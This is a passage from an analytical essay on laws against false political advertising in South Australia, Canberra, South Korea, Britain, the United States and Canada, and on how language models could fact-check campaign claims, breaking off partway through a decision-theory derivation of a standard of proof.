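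### Lee Jae-myung's three remarks

South Korean courts considered remarks that a candidate made about himself. Lee Jae-myung, the Democratic Party's candidate in the 2022 presidential election, was a former mayor of Seongnam, near Seoul, where prosecutors were investigating several property developments. In a 2021 television interview, according to The Korea Times (2025), Lee said he did not know Kim Moon-ki, a senior official on one of the projects, who had died. He also said a photograph of the two of them on an overseas golf trip had been cropped to make them look close. At a parliamentary audit, he said the land ministry had pressured the city over another development, at Baekhyeon-dong.

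Prosecutors charged Lee under an election law that covers false statements about a candidate's acts, among other things. The courts' answers depended on exactly what each remark asserted:

| Remark | Trial court, November 2024 | Appeal court, March 2025 | Supreme Court, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| He did not know Kim | Not guilty | Not guilty: about perception, not an act | Acquittal upheld |
| The golf photograph was "manipulated" | Guilty | Not guilty: did not necessarily deny playing golf | False: implied that they had not played golf |
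| The ministry pressured and threatened the city | Guilty | Not guilty: an opinion | False: no such threat occurred |

The trial court gave Lee a one-year prison sentence, suspended for two years, which would have barred him from running for office for ten years. The appeal court then acquitted him on all charges. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun, the appeal court reasoned that "did not know" described a perception and that the Baekhyeon-dong remarks expressed an opinion.

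The courts disagreed about Lee's remark that the photograph was manipulated. The remark was partly true, because someone had cropped the photograph from a group picture. The appeal court thought the remark was compatible with Lee having played golf with Kim. The Supreme Court, as Korea Daily reported, said that in context it could only mean that Lee had not played golf with Kim on the trip.

The Supreme Court also treated the alleged threat as a specific event. Lee had said that the ministry threatened to accuse the city of dereliction of duty. According to Asia Business Daily's *Supreme Court Overturns Lee Jaemyung's Acquittal*, ten of the twelve justices joined the majority, which found that no such threat had occurred. A threat to make a particular accusation either happened or didn't, though the word "pressured" on its own might have been a matter of interpretation.

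The case has no final verdict. The Supreme Court sent it back to the Seoul High Court, which postponed the hearings indefinitely after Lee became president in June 2025. In October 2026 the head of that court told a parliamentary audit that the trial was suspended under Article 84 of the constitution, which protects a sitting president from most prosecutions (김, 2026, *서울고법원장 "李 재판, '종결' 아냐...헌법 84조로 '중단'"*). A bill before the National Assembly would remove "acts" from the offence. That change could end the case without a finding of guilt or innocence (이, 2026, *'조작기소 특검법' 시행 눈앞…李 대통령 중단된 재판 향방 주목*).

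Lee's predecessor, Yoon Suk-yeol, faced charges over plainer denials. Xinhua's *S. Korea's ex-President Yoon faces election nullification over suspended election law sentence* (2026) reports that a Seoul court convicted Yoon in July 2026 of making false statements during the same presidential campaign. Prosecutors had accused him of falsely saying that neither he nor his wife had ever met a shamanist broker, and that he had never introduced a lawyer to a former tax official. Witnesses or records can establish whether a meeting or an introduction took place, whereas whether one person "knows" another depends partly on what the speaker means by knowing. An appeal court has since heard Yoon's case, and *尹 '397억 선거법 유죄', 1·2심 모두 '이재명 파기환송' 법리 인용* (백, 2026) reports that both it and the trial court cited the reasoning of the Supreme Court's ruling on Lee.

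### Whether the line is too unstable to use

These cases support the serious objection that a law which depends on whether a sentence states a fact might punish people for guessing wrong. If senior judges with months to think cannot agree on the answer, a campaign worker approving a leaflet can't be expected to know it, and neither can an electoral commissioner with two days to answer a complaint. Critics can add that a judge's politics may influence a close call without anyone noticing, including the judge.

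Appeal courts see an unusual selection of cases, because complaints about clear-cut statements rarely reach them. A wrong count of closed hospitals is plainly a factual claim, and the statement that a government has "lost its way" is plainly an opinion. Disagreement among appeal judges is therefore weak evidence of how often it is hard to tell whether a statement in an ordinary campaign is factual. Measuring that would take a large sample of routine complaints, read independently by several people.

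South Australia's experience is fairly reassuring. The politicians and officials Ng interviewed there all said the law had not deterred legitimate speech, and Ng suggests this may be because it covers only factual statements. But these interviewees are also the people best placed to cope with uncertainty about what counts as factual. Ng found that party directors go over the wording of advertisements with lawyers, and sometimes with the premier. An independent candidate may have nobody to consult about whether a statement falls under the law.

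The South African joint judgment gives the speaker the benefit of the doubt, which is a workable rule for unclear cases. It makes the law more predictable for anyone who stays well away from the line, and it means that most mistakes leave a questionable claim in circulation instead of punishing an acceptable one. But parties can learn to exploit the rule, since they can easily add phrases such as "the report shows" or "we believe". Van der Westhuizen's Costa Rica example is the best safeguard against this, because it focuses on what the reader would come away believing. A court can accept that the reader's impression matters and still give speakers the benefit of real doubt.

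### Splitting a sentence into parts a model can check

A court has to decide whether a statement is one of fact, because liability depends on it. A language model writing a fact-check can instead divide a sentence into parts and assess each separately. For the Nkandla message, a model could compare the figure of R246 million with the report, state that the report made no finding of theft, and add that it did find misappropriation from which Zuma benefited. The model could then let readers judge from those findings whether this amounts to "stealing". That answer would have helped voters whichever group of judges was right.

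Labels and refusals don't allow this. A platform that labels the message "false" sides with Zondo, and a model that refuses to write it goes further, because only a minority of the judges thought the message unlawful. A fact-check is therefore the better choice when it is really unclear whether a sentence states a fact.

Splitting a statement into its literal claims can also miss what it implies. The literal claims in Lee's remark about the photograph, that a group picture existed and that somebody had cropped it, were both true, but the Supreme Court objected to what the remark implied. A model that checks only literal claims would pass it. To check implications, a model has to decide what an ordinary listener would infer, and the Korean courts disagreed about that.

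Researchers have worked on the sorting step, usually called claim detection, for about a decade. ClaimBuster, a system that Naeemul Hassan and colleagues described in 2017, sorted sentences from American presidential debates into those with no factual claim, those with an unimportant one and those with one worth checking. A claim is checkable if evidence could settle it, but whether it is worth checking also depends on how much the public would care. Annotators can therefore agree on what a sentence means and still label it differently.

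Lev Konstantinovskiy and colleagues tried to reduce that problem in *Toward Automated Factchecking* (2021), a collaboration with the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. They asked volunteers to sort sentences from political television programmes into categories including quantities, causes, laws, predictions and personal experience. The volunteers agreed fairly well on whether a sentence contained a claim, but noticeably less on which type it was. This is roughly what you would expect from the court cases, since a sentence such as the O-Bahn flyer's belongs in more than one category.

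*AFaCTA* (Jingwei Ni and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition close to the reasoning in *Hanna*. It counts a sentence as a factual claim if the sentence explicitly presents some verifiable fact, even when it also contains an opinion. The researchers had a language model label each sentence from a set of political speeches in three ways: by answering directly, by extracting the facts first, and by arguing both sides. The model's labels were at least as reliable as those of human experts when the three answers agreed, but much less reliable when they conflicted. A system can therefore use disagreement to identify doubtful sentences, then send them to a person or leave them unlabelled.

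*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), by Dasha Metropolitansky and Jonathan Larson of Microsoft, describes Claimify, a system that extracts claims from text with similar caution. It removes content that nobody could verify, and it extracts no claim from an ambiguous sentence unless the surrounding text settles the meaning. This resembles the rule that doubt favours the speaker. The approach suits automatic labelling better than answering voters' questions, because a voter who asks about an ambiguous claim would usually prefer to hear its possible meanings and which of them the evidence supports.

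In the 2024 round of CheckThat!, an annual research competition, the best system for English political debates had an F1 score of about 0.80 for finding sentences worth fact-checking. (F1 combines missed claims and false alarms into one number, and 1 is a perfect score.) The system used a small open-weight model, and current models are far more capable. But higher scores will be hard to interpret because the benchmark treats human labels as the correct answers. Once a model's labels differ from the annotators' labels about as often as the annotators' labels differ from one another, a better score may only mean that the model has learned the annotators' habits. These scores also don't measure whether a model's eventual verdict on a claim is right.

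The legal test is supposed to reflect how ordinary readers understand a statement, but those readers are not very consistent at telling fact from opinion. In 2018 the Pew Research Center asked about 5,000 American adults to sort five factual statements from five opinions. Only 26 per cent identified all five factual statements correctly, and 35 per cent identified all five opinions. Republicans and Democrats were both more likely to classify a statement of either kind as factual if it favoured their own side. A judge who asks how an "ordinary reasonable reader" would understand a leaflet is applying a legal standard and does not have to poll real readers, but a model trained on real readers' reactions would learn their partisan errors along with their understanding of the language.

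## How wrong a statement must be before anyone acts

An advertisement breaches section 113 only if it contains a statement that is inaccurate and misleading to a material extent, so a factual error alone is not enough. South Australian judges have mostly tested whether a statement is inaccurate and misleading by comparing the advertisement with whatever it claimed to report. They have had more trouble with "material extent", because two lines of reasoning give the phrase quite different meanings.

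### Inaccurate: the advertisement beside its source

The leading case, *Cameron v Becker* (1995), concerned a Labor television advertisement about school closures. According to the advertisement, the Liberals, then led by Dean Brown, had said that "any school with less than three hundred students" would be "subject to closure". It added that the state had 363 such schools. Labor was paraphrasing a radio interview with a Liberal spokesman, Rob Lucas.

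| | Labor's advertisement | Lucas in the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Schools at risk | Any with fewer than 300 students | A small number with very few students |
| Scale | 363 schools | Certainly not 200 |
| Schools with 300 students | Just above the supposed cut-off | Not being considered for closure |
| Who would close schools | The Liberals | Either party, in a small continuing programme |

Justice Olsson made this comparison in the Supreme Court and called the advertisement "patently inconsistent" with what Lucas had said. The Labor official who had authorised it lost an appeal against conviction.

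Lucas ruled out closing schools with 300 students but gave no figure for a "very small" school, so a listener could wonder about one with 150. The advertisement's paraphrase turned that gap into a stated policy covering every school with fewer than 300 students. Olsson called the result a gross distortion.

The advertisement reported what the Liberals "have stated", so the court had to check a past statement rather than a future policy. The advertisement would still have misreported the interview if a Liberal government had later closed every small school in the state. It would have been accurate if Lucas had announced the closures and the party had later dropped the plan.

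The court took "inaccurate" to mean incorrect. Pender (2022), in *Regulating Truth and Lies in Political Advertising*, suggests that the word could also cover statements that are inexact or partly wrong, whereas "untrue", the term in the repealed federal law, arguably requires a more fundamental falsehood. The difference didn't matter in *Cameron*, where the paraphrase was wrong under either meaning.

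A claim can also be inaccurate because it comes too early. In 2014 the premier, Jay Weatherill, posted on Facebook that a new code of conduct meant shoppers could be sure that eggs accredited as free-range in South Australia really were free-range. The code existed but was not yet in force, so someone who checked only whether it existed would have missed the error. Ng recounts that the electoral commission required Labor to correct the post and publish a retraction.

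### Misleading: what the reader comes away believing

A statement is misleading if it is likely to lead people into an error of thought, judgment or conduct. In *King v Electoral Commissioner* (1998), the Supreme Court considered a newspaper advertisement from the 1997 state election. Its message was that a vote for Labor would make the party's leader, Mike Rann, premier, and that a vote for an independent or an Australian Democrat would do the same, "thanks to preferences".

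South Australian voters rank the candidates. When a candidate drops out of the count, each of that candidate's ballots passes to the voter's next choice. Someone who ranked an independent first and a Liberal second would help the Liberal if the independent dropped out. Justice Prior found the advertisement incorrect because a vote for an independent or a Democrat did not "give" anyone Rann. It was misleading because it suggested that preferences flowed to Labor automatically, when each voter decides where they go.

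In *King* the false statement and the false impression were nearly the same thing, so the same reasoning covered both elements. But an advertiser can create a false impression without making a false statement, by reporting something accurate and leaving the reader to draw the wrong conclusion.

A Labor advertisement from the 2024 election in Canberra may be an example. It stated that the Liberals had never governed the territory without support from independents, and a new party, Independents for Canberra, complained. The likely message was that voting for an independent could put the Liberals in power, much like the 1997 warning that it would put Labor in power. But Labor's claim was about the past, so people could check it against the record of earlier parliaments, and Labor left the prediction to the reader. The commissioner did not uphold the complaint, and the party told Ng it disagreed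 with the decision.

When truth-in-political-advertising laws don't cover accurate statements that mislead, campaigns have a reason to write them. But this gap also protects a good deal of fair argument, since almost any true fact about an opponent will lead some readers to conclude too much.

### Two readings of "material extent"

A South Australian complaint that Ng cites helps show what "material extent" excludes. It concerned a claim of $5 million in overspending, when the real figure was $3.8 million. The complaint failed because the error, an exaggeration of nearly a third, was not considered material. The correct figure would have supported much the same criticism. In *Cameron*, by contrast, an accurate paraphrase would have said that a few very small schools might close under either party, which is no criticism of the Liberals.

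On this reading, "material" describes the size and importance of the distortion. The Federal Court had explained the word similarly in *Dela Cruz*, a 1992 immigration case, saying that a false detail is material if it is "of moment or of significance" and not trivial. In *Cameron*, Olsson did not ask whether the school advertisement had changed any votes. In *King*, Prior found that the advertisement breached section 113 but had not affected the result and had never been likely to.

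Justice Bleby read the phrase differently in *Featherston v Tully (No 2)* (2002), the case about Peter Lewis's assurance that he would not support a Labor government. He took it to require statements so serious that electors did not in fact have "a fair and free opportunity" to elect the candidate the majority preferred. These words closely follow the test English judges set in *Woodward v Sarsons* (1875) for cancelling an election. A test for deciding whether a whole vote should stand is much harder to meet than one that excludes trivial errors.

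Suppose a party posts the flyer about four hospital closures, when there was only one, to 600 homes in a seat that the other side wins by 4,000 votes. Reporting four closures instead of one is a serious distortion, so under the reasoning in *King* the flyer is a breach. Under Bleby's test it probably isn't, because 600 households could not have deprived the electorate of a fair choice. Under that test, the same flyer could become unlawful if the party posted it in a marginal seat.

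Ng quotes a less demanding version of the *Featherston* test from the legal scholar Ravi Baltutis. It requires showing only that deceit has probably misled "a substantial number of electors", not that the election would have gone the other way. Whether there is a breach still depends on how many people believed the statement.

The reading in *Cameron* and *King* seems better. Parliament set out separately when a court may void an election because of misleading advertising, so it had little need to put a similar test inside the offence. It is also hard to see how a commissioner could apply Bleby's test three weeks before polling day, when nobody has voted. The result in *Featherston* may not have depended on what "material extent" meant, since the court found that Lewis's advertising was not misleading when it appeared.

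*King* and *Featherston* were both attempts to overturn an election, which helps explain the conflict. A petitioner has to deal with the effect on the vote at some stage, so it may make little practical difference whether the judge considers that effect under section 113 or afterwards. But it makes a large difference to a commissioner who only wants a party to withdraw a flyer.

### The proposal to drop the phrase

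After a 2009 by-election in the seat of Frome, the electoral commissioner recommended removing "material extent" from the section. The commissioner said that having to prove an advertisement would affect the outcome was onerous and distracted staff from running the election. Without the phrase, the office could judge advertisements on accuracy alone.

This complaint assumes something close to the *Featherston* reading. If the phrase only excludes trivial errors, the commissioner never has to prove an effect on the outcome, and most of the burden disappears. Parliament could have solved the problem by defining the phrase, but it has neither defined it nor removed it from the Act.

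There is also a constitutional reason for keeping the threshold. The High Court has held since 1992 that the Australian constitution implies a freedom of political communication, and a law that restricts this freedom must be proportionate to a legitimate purpose. The Supreme Court upheld section 113 against such a challenge in *Cameron*, before the High Court developed its present test. Pender thinks the South Australian and ACT laws would probably pass the newer test too, in part because they impose only a modest burden. They apply to materially inaccurate and misleading statements of fact in electoral advertisements, and affect only the people responsible for them. Without the threshold, the same penalties would apply to smaller mistakes and would be harder for the state to justify.

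Dropping the phrase might have a limited effect, since an error that misleads nobody would still be lawful. But the $5 million claim would have misled readers about the amount, if only by $1.2 million. A commissioner judging on accuracy alone would have had to act on it, and on every rounded figure that an opponent reported.

### What commissioners have found false

South Australia has no system for publishing its commissioners' findings, so they are harder to study than judgments. But press reports and retractions show how commissioners have applied the test in some recent cases.

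The commissioner, Mick Sherry, ruled against the Liberals' O-Bahn flyer in April 2021. The flyer was false because it attributed an extension of the busway to Labor, but the demolitions it mentioned were realistic. A transport department report had already concluded that extending the busway to Golden Grove would destroy too many homes and trees, and the government had promised to upgrade a road instead. Someone who checked only whether an extension would require demolitions could easily have passed the flyer.

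In May of that year, Labor's leader, Peter Malinauskas, shared a news article about "secret" plans to remove doctors and nurses from Adelaide hospitals. Malinauskas added that the Liberal government was "secretly planning to cut even more doctors and nurses". The words "even more" implied that there had already been cuts. Ng sets the post against the Auditor-General's latest annual report, which gave these comparisons for 2020:

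| | Compared with 2019 | Compared with 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | Fewer | Not fewer |
| Doctors in public hospitals | Not fewer | Not fewer |

The claim of earlier cuts therefore had some support for nurses, counting from 2019, but none for doctors in either year. The figures could not show what the government was planning. In the retraction he published in July, Malinauskas called the statement incorrect and added that his office did not have sufficient evidence for it. These are separate admissions, because a claim can lack evidence without being contradicted by the record.

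The state election was not due until March 2022, so in the autumn of 2021 nobody could have shown that a flyer or a Facebook post would deny voters a fair choice almost a year later. Unless the commissioner was guessing about the effect on voters, these findings rest on how serious the distortion was, as in *Cameron* and *King*.

The 2024 ruling in Canberra on the words attributed to Leanne Castley depended on a qualification that Labor's advertisement left out. Castley thought abortion should not be *readily* available on request. Someone with that view may want a waiting period, a doctor's approval or a time limit, and still accept that abortion should be legal. The advertisement presented her opposition to easy access as support for a ban. It ran on prime-time television, but the retraction appeared only on social media.

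A short omission can thus be material while a $1.2 million error is not. In Castley's case, the missing words changed the position voters were asked to reject. Castley was on the restrictive side of the debate, but this didn't help Labor because the advertisement presented the words as Castley's own.

The school advertisement, the O-Bahn flyer and the Castley advertisement all attributed to an opponent something the opponent had not said or proposed. Such claims are relatively easy to judge, because there is usually an interview, a policy document or a survey answer to compare them with. There is no single source for checking a claim that a government's policies caused longer hospital waits. The selection of cases is small, but it suggests that the law works best against misquotation and invented policies.

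### What a model should compare

A language model that fact-checks a political claim can follow the same steps. It could do so for the school advertisement even if the figure of 363 was correct. It would find the interview and report that Lucas had said nearly the opposite. It would then say that viewers were likely to conclude that 363 schools were in danger. Finally, it would explain that the correction removes the whole basis for the attack, because Lucas expected a small number of closures under either party.

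A model's verdict can depend heavily on which source it checks. Malinauskas's post closely followed the headline of the article it linked to, so a model that compared the two might well have rated the post as supported. It would have needed the Auditor-General's figures to detect the problem with "even more". Web searches tend to return news reports about a claim before the document the claim is based on, and several reports may repeat the same paraphrase. If a model can't find the original interview or report, it should tell the user which secondary account it relied on.

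The impression a statement gives needs separate attention, as it did with Lee Jae-myung's remark about the photograph, and here a model can do more than a commissioner can. To give a useful answer about Labor's advertisement on independents, a model would check the history of Liberal governments in the ACT and then add that past alliances do not determine whom the next independents will support.

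One way to judge how much an error matters is to put the correct fact into the advertisement and check whether its argument still holds. A government that overspent by $3.8 million, rather than the advertised $5 million, can still be criticized for overspending. But the result depends on the argument. If the advertisement had called the $5 million the largest overspend in the state's history, and the previous record was $4 million, correcting the same error would have defeated the argument.

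This matters most for labels. If a platform labels the $5 million claim "false", many readers will conclude that there was no overspending, which is further from the truth than the original claim. A written answer can avoid this by giving the correct figure, so it can mention errors too small for any regulator to act on. An automatic label needs a threshold much like "material extent".

### One threshold or several grades

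Section 113 has a single threshold because the commissioner decides only whether to act. Fact-checkers, who only publish their conclusions, often use a scale. The American site PolitiFact has six grades: true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false and "pants on fire", for claims that are both false and ridiculous. The *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker awarded one to four "Pinocchios". Other organisations, including FactCheck.org, explain their findings without a grade.

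Rating scales let a fact-checker distinguish an exaggeration from an invention, but they also combine questions that section 113 separates. PolitiFact rates a claim half true if it is partly accurate but omits important details or takes things out of context, and mostly false if it contains some truth but ignores critical facts that would give a different impression. Two fact-checkers could agree on every fact about the O-Bahn flyer and still choose different grades, because one gives more weight to the real loss of homes and the other to the invented Labor plan.

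Chloe Lim's *Checking How Fact-Checkers Check* (2018) compared the ratings of PolitiFact and the *Post*. The two outlets had both examined only about one statement in ten. On those statements, their agreement was 0.52 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. Researchers who code data usually want a much higher figure. The outlets agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less on statements ranging from half true to mostly false.

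Some of this disagreement may come from the method, since the overlap was small and Lim had to match two scales that do not line up exactly. *"Fact-Checking" Fact Checkers* (Sian Lee and colleagues, 2023) found much closer agreement between PolitiFact and Snopes, a site best known for investigating rumours. Among 749 claims that both had checked, only one pair of verdicts really conflicted.

However, the researchers made that count after setting aside minor differences in rating, and minor differences are what separate the middle grades. Snopes also handles many viral hoaxes, which are easier to judge than a politician's selective use of statistics. So the two studies are compatible. Professional fact-checkers seldom reach opposite conclusions about a claim, but they are not very consistent about how false a partly false claim is.

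A single threshold may not be more reliable in every case, because people will also disagree about claims close to it. A mistake there has greater consequences, since it can wrongly force a retraction or wrongly prevent one. A fact-checker who chooses "half true" over "mostly false" does little damage if the accompanying article is good. But a six-grade scale has five boundaries where fact-checkers can make mistakes, and most contested campaign claims fall near the middle of the scale.

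A model asked to choose from six grades will always choose one, and its answer will look equally precise whether the claim is plainly made up or is a matter of emphasis that experts would disagree about. Where a platform needs a short label, two or three broad categories are easier to defend. In a written fact-check, the model can leave out the grade and say that the government did overspend, but by $3.8 million, not $5 million.

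## How sure a judge must be, and whether the speaker must have known

Suppose a leaflet says that a health minister has privately agreed to close a hospital. The minister denies it, and neither side can produce a document. The result depends on the burden of proof, the rule that decides which side loses when the evidence does not settle the matter. The leaflet stays in circulation if the complainant has the burden, but must be withdrawn if the party that printed it does.

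Suppose a leaked email suggests that the claim is probably false. Whether "probably" is enough depends on the standard of proof. Civil courts usually decide on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not), while criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Even if the claim is certainly false, the party may have believed it, and legal systems differ most over whether that belief should matter.

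### The standard under section 113

Accounts of section 113 disagree about the standard of proof. Some give it as the balance of probabilities and others as beyond reasonable doubt. Both standards appear in South Australia's *Electoral Act 1985*, but they apply to different decisions:

| Decision | What someone has to establish | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| The commissioner requests a withdrawal or retraction | The commissioner must be "satisfied" that the advertisement breaches the section | None stated |
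| The Supreme Court orders a withdrawal or retraction | The commissioner must prove the breach | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| A court convicts the advertiser | The prosecution must prove the offence | Beyond reasonable doubt, as in any criminal trial |
| A court voids an election | The petitioner must show that misleading advertising affected the result | Balance of probabilities |

The Act requires both the commissioner and the court to be "satisfied", but adds "beyond reasonable doubt" only for the court. Parliament must have meant to let the commissioner act on less certainty. It did not say how much less, but a commissioner who thought a claim was probably accurate could hardly be satisfied that it was inaccurate.

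The civil standard of proof, the balance of probabilities, applies to election petitions under section 113 but not to prosecutions such as *Cameron*. *King*, *Featherston* and *Hanna* were all petitions, and these three make up most of the well-known judgments on the section. That is probably why some commentators say the civil standard applies to the whole section.

A court order that punishes nobody does not usually require proof to the criminal standard. Parliament seems to have wanted advertising to be hard to suppress. Under the Act as it stood in 2010, the Supreme Court could grant an injunction against most breaches of electoral law if there were "reasonable grounds to suppose" that someone might commit one. Parliament excluded the advertising offences from that power, so the commissioner could not use it to stop a disputed advertisement on suspicion.

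However, parties usually comply with the commissioner's requests, so most disputes are settled under the lower, unstated standard. A party that disagrees can refuse and make the commissioner prove the breach in court, but that takes time and brings bad publicity during a campaign. In Canberra, a couple of the people Ng interviewed were frustrated that they could not appeal against the commissioner's decisions, particularly on more nuanced claims.

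Complainants have to supply most of the evidence. At the 2018 South Australian election, the commission received 38 complaints about misleading advertising and closed 14 of them because the complainants had not provided enough evidence. Closing these complaints did not mean the advertisements were accurate. Complainants can more easily prove who authorised an advertisement, because a court accepts the name given in it as proof unless someone shows otherwise.

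### Strict liability and its two defences

Section 113 imposes strict liability, so the prosecution does not have to prove that the advertiser knew the statement was false or meant to deceive. An advertiser can still avoid conviction in two ways.

The Act provides a defence for people who can establish that they had no part in deciding what the advertisement said, and that nobody could reasonably have expected them to know it was wrong and misleading. A newspaper that printed a party's advertisement might be able to do so. The Labor official in *Cameron* could not, because he had approved the text of the advertisement about school closures. By the same reasoning, a candidate who approves a leaflet drafted by a language model would find it hard to use this defence. Elections ACT's *Frequently asked questions* describes the same defence in Canberra's law, and South Australia included a similar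 one in its 2024 ban on artificially generated depictions.

The other defence, an honest and reasonable mistake of fact, comes from the general criminal law. Once a defendant points to evidence of such a mistaken belief, the prosecution must prove that the defendant did not hold it or that it was unreasonable. The official in *Cameron* said he had understood the Liberal spokesman to mean that any school with fewer than 300 students might close. The court thought no reasonable person could have understood the interview that way, so the defence failed.

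Neither defence affects a retraction. The commissioner's request and the Supreme Court's order both depend on what the advertisement contains, not on the advertiser's state of mind. This seems right, since an honest mistake about hospital closures misleads voters as much as a lie does. Fault matters more when a court decides whether to punish someone.

Another practical argument for strict liability is that a campaign's knowledge is hard to prove. Its beliefs are spread across a party director, a researcher and perhaps an advertising agency, and outsiders rarely see what they told one another. If the prosecution had to prove knowledge, parties would also have a reason not to check their claims. The main argument against strict liability is that people who fear making an innocent error may not say things that are true. The defence of reasonable mistake answers much of this objection, but a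 small campaign may not want to rely on persuading a court that its mistake was reasonable.

### Reasonable belief in Britain and actual malice in the United States

British law divides the burden of proof between the petitioner and the speaker. Under section 106, the petitioner must prove that the statement about a candidate's character was false. According to a digest of *Aehmed v Afzal* (2008), a dispute over an alleged smear campaign in a local election, the court's view was that the defendant did not have to prove the allegations true. But a speaker who made a false statement escapes liability only by showing that they believed it and had reasonable grounds to do so. A speaker who sincerely but carelessly believes a false statement can therefore be liable, although Woolas lost his seat over statements he did not believe.

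Election petitions are civil proceedings, but the judges apply the criminal standard of proof. In *Regina v Rowe, ex parte Mainwaring and Others* (1992), the Court of Appeal held that a corrupt practice, the more serious class of election offence, must be proved beyond reasonable doubt. It did not want different courts to apply different standards to the same accusation. The court took the same approach in *Afzal, Regina (on the Application of) v Election Court and others* (2005), because the allegations were so serious. But it allowed Afzal's appeal because the election commissioner who tried the case had not given him enough opportunity to answer the allegations.

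The American rule protects speakers much more. It comes from a defamation case about a political advertisement, *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). Civil rights campaigners had bought a full page in the newspaper to describe how the authorities in Alabama treated protesters. The text contained several errors. For example, it said the police had arrested Martin Luther King seven times, when the correct number was four. L. B. Sullivan, an official who supervised the Montgomery police, won $500,000 from an Alabama jury.

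The Supreme Court overturned the award. It held that a public official must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The term is misleading, because it has nothing to do with spite. The official must prove actual malice with "convincing clarity", a standard of proof between the usual civil and criminal ones. The newspaper could have found the errors by checking its own files, but the court considered its failure to do so negligence at most.

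In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), which concerned a candidate's televised speech, the court said a speaker is reckless only if they actually had serious doubts about whether the statement was true. The judges conceded that this could reward ignorance. A campaign that checks a rumour and finds a problem creates evidence against itself, which it could have avoided by not checking. The judges accepted this because they thought a stricter rule would deter people from making true statements about officials.

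If a party reports four hospital closures because a usually reliable newspaper made a mistake, the South Australian commissioner can still request a retraction, but a prosecution would probably fail. If the mistake concerned a candidate's criminal record, a British speaker would have to show reasonable grounds for believing the story. An American candidate suing for defamation would lose unless the speaker at least seriously doubted it. *United States v. Alvarez* is the central American case on the separate question of whether the government may ban political falsehoods at all.

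### Canada removes a word and puts it back

Until January 2019, section 91 of the *Canada Elections Act* (2003) applied only to people who "knowingly" made or published a false statement about a candidate's character or conduct. When Parliament replaced "character or conduct" with a list of personal facts, it also removed "knowingly".

The government did not think this changed much. In October 2018 an official told the parliamentary committee considering the bill that the offence still required intent, according to openparliament.ca (2018). Someone who shared a false post believing it was true would not usually face a charge. The office that enforces the Act took a similar position. One of the office's managers treated the knowledge requirement as "implied", according to Law Times' *Court hears constitutional challenge to election law prohibiting certain false statements*.

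The Canadian Constitution Foundation, a charity that brings civil liberties cases, did not want speakers to depend on an official's reading of a law whose maximum penalty included five years in prison. It argued that Parliament had added "knowingly" in 2001 and that courts presume Parliament does not add words for no reason, so removing the word should also have had an effect.

Justice Breese Davies of the Ontario Superior Court agreed and struck down the provision in February 2021 in *Canadian Constitution Foundation v. Canada (Attorney General)*, as reported in Law Times' *Superior Court rules federal election misinformation law unconstitutional* (2021). Eve Gaumond (2021) explains in Lawfare that the attorney general had conceded that a ban covering accidental falsehoods would unjustifiably limit free expression, so Davies only had to decide whether section 91 covered them.

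Other sections of the Act expressly required knowledge, so leaving that requirement out of section 91 looked deliberate. The government's own evidence also hurt its case. A director of investigations swore that prosecutors would still need to prove knowledge, but also suggested that they could charge someone who was reckless about the truth. In Canadian law, a reckless person is aware of a risk and takes it anyway, which is less than knowing that a statement is false. If recklessness was enough, section 91 could not implicitly require knowledge.

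Parliament responded within months with the *Budget Implementation Act, 2021, No. 1*. An official told the finance committee that the amendment would make clear that speakers "needed to know that the statement was false", according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #53 for Finance in the 43rd Parliament, 2nd Session*. The word "knowingly" was not restored to section 91 of the *Canada Elections Act*, which still lacked it in March 2026. It appears instead in the Act's list of offences, which makes a person guilty only if they knowingly contravene section 91. Somebody who repeats a false story in good faith may contravene the section, but commits no offence.

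Parliament used the same design in June 2026. The Government of Canada's *Strong and Free Elections Act* (2026) prohibits false or misleading information in candidates' nomination papers, and these prohibitions do not expressly require knowledge. The matching offences, however, apply only to people who contravene the prohibitions knowingly.

The 2021 ruling is weaker evidence against strict liability than it first appears. Because of the attorney general's concession, Davies never had to weigh the harm of accidental falsehoods against the harm of punishing them. And the Canadian offence could lead to prison, while section 113 carries only a fine. The South Australian Supreme Court upheld section 113 in *Cameron* and thought the defence of reasonable mistake was available.

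Requiring knowledge may also mean that a law is rarely used. Gaumond notes that by 2021 nobody had been convicted under section 91 or its predecessors, which date from 1908. One likely reason is that knowledge is hard to prove, although the narrow range of statements covered and a lack of interest in prosecuting could also explain it.

### A retraction for lack of evidence

When Peter Malinauskas retracted his 2021 claim about secret cuts to hospital staff, he called it incorrect and admitted, in wording the commissioner requested, that his office lacked sufficient evidence for it. Section 113 prohibits statements that are inaccurate and misleading, but it does not require advertisers to have evidence, so a guess that turns out to be accurate does not breach it.

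That admission comes close to putting the burden of proof on the speaker. A commissioner might be tempted to do so because a complainant can hardly prove that there is no secret plan. The government would deny having one whether or not it did. The accuser can much more easily show what the accusation was based on. If complainants always had to disprove such claims, a party could safely accuse its opponents of anything by saying they were doing it in secret.

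One reading of the retraction leaves the burden of proof unchanged. Someone who states as fact that a government is secretly planning cuts also implies that they have grounds for saying so. If they have none, that implication is false, and a complainant can prove it by showing that the speaker relied on a news article that did not support the claim. On this reading the retraction was justified, though saying "we had no evidence for this" would have been more precise than calling the claim of a secret plan "incorrect".

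New Zealand's advertising code explicitly puts the burden of proof on advertisers, who must be able to substantiate factual information even in advocacy advertising. This rule is easier to defend when the worst outcome is losing an advertisement. A criminal court that convicted people for failing to prove their political claims would punish many who were right but could not name their source.

### Working out how sure to be

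These standards are easier to compare once we state how much harm a mistake would do. In *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (1968), the American law professor John Kaplan showed how to calculate a standard of proof from that harm. The same calculation works for deciding whether to call a political claim false.

Let p be the probability that the claim is false. Let C_FP be the harm from marking an acceptable claim as false (a false positive), and C_FN the harm from passing a false claim as acceptable (a false negative). Correct decisions do no harm.

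If the decision-maker calls the claim false, there is a 1 − p chance that this is a mistake, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If the decision-maker lets the claim pass, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Calling it false is the better choice when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

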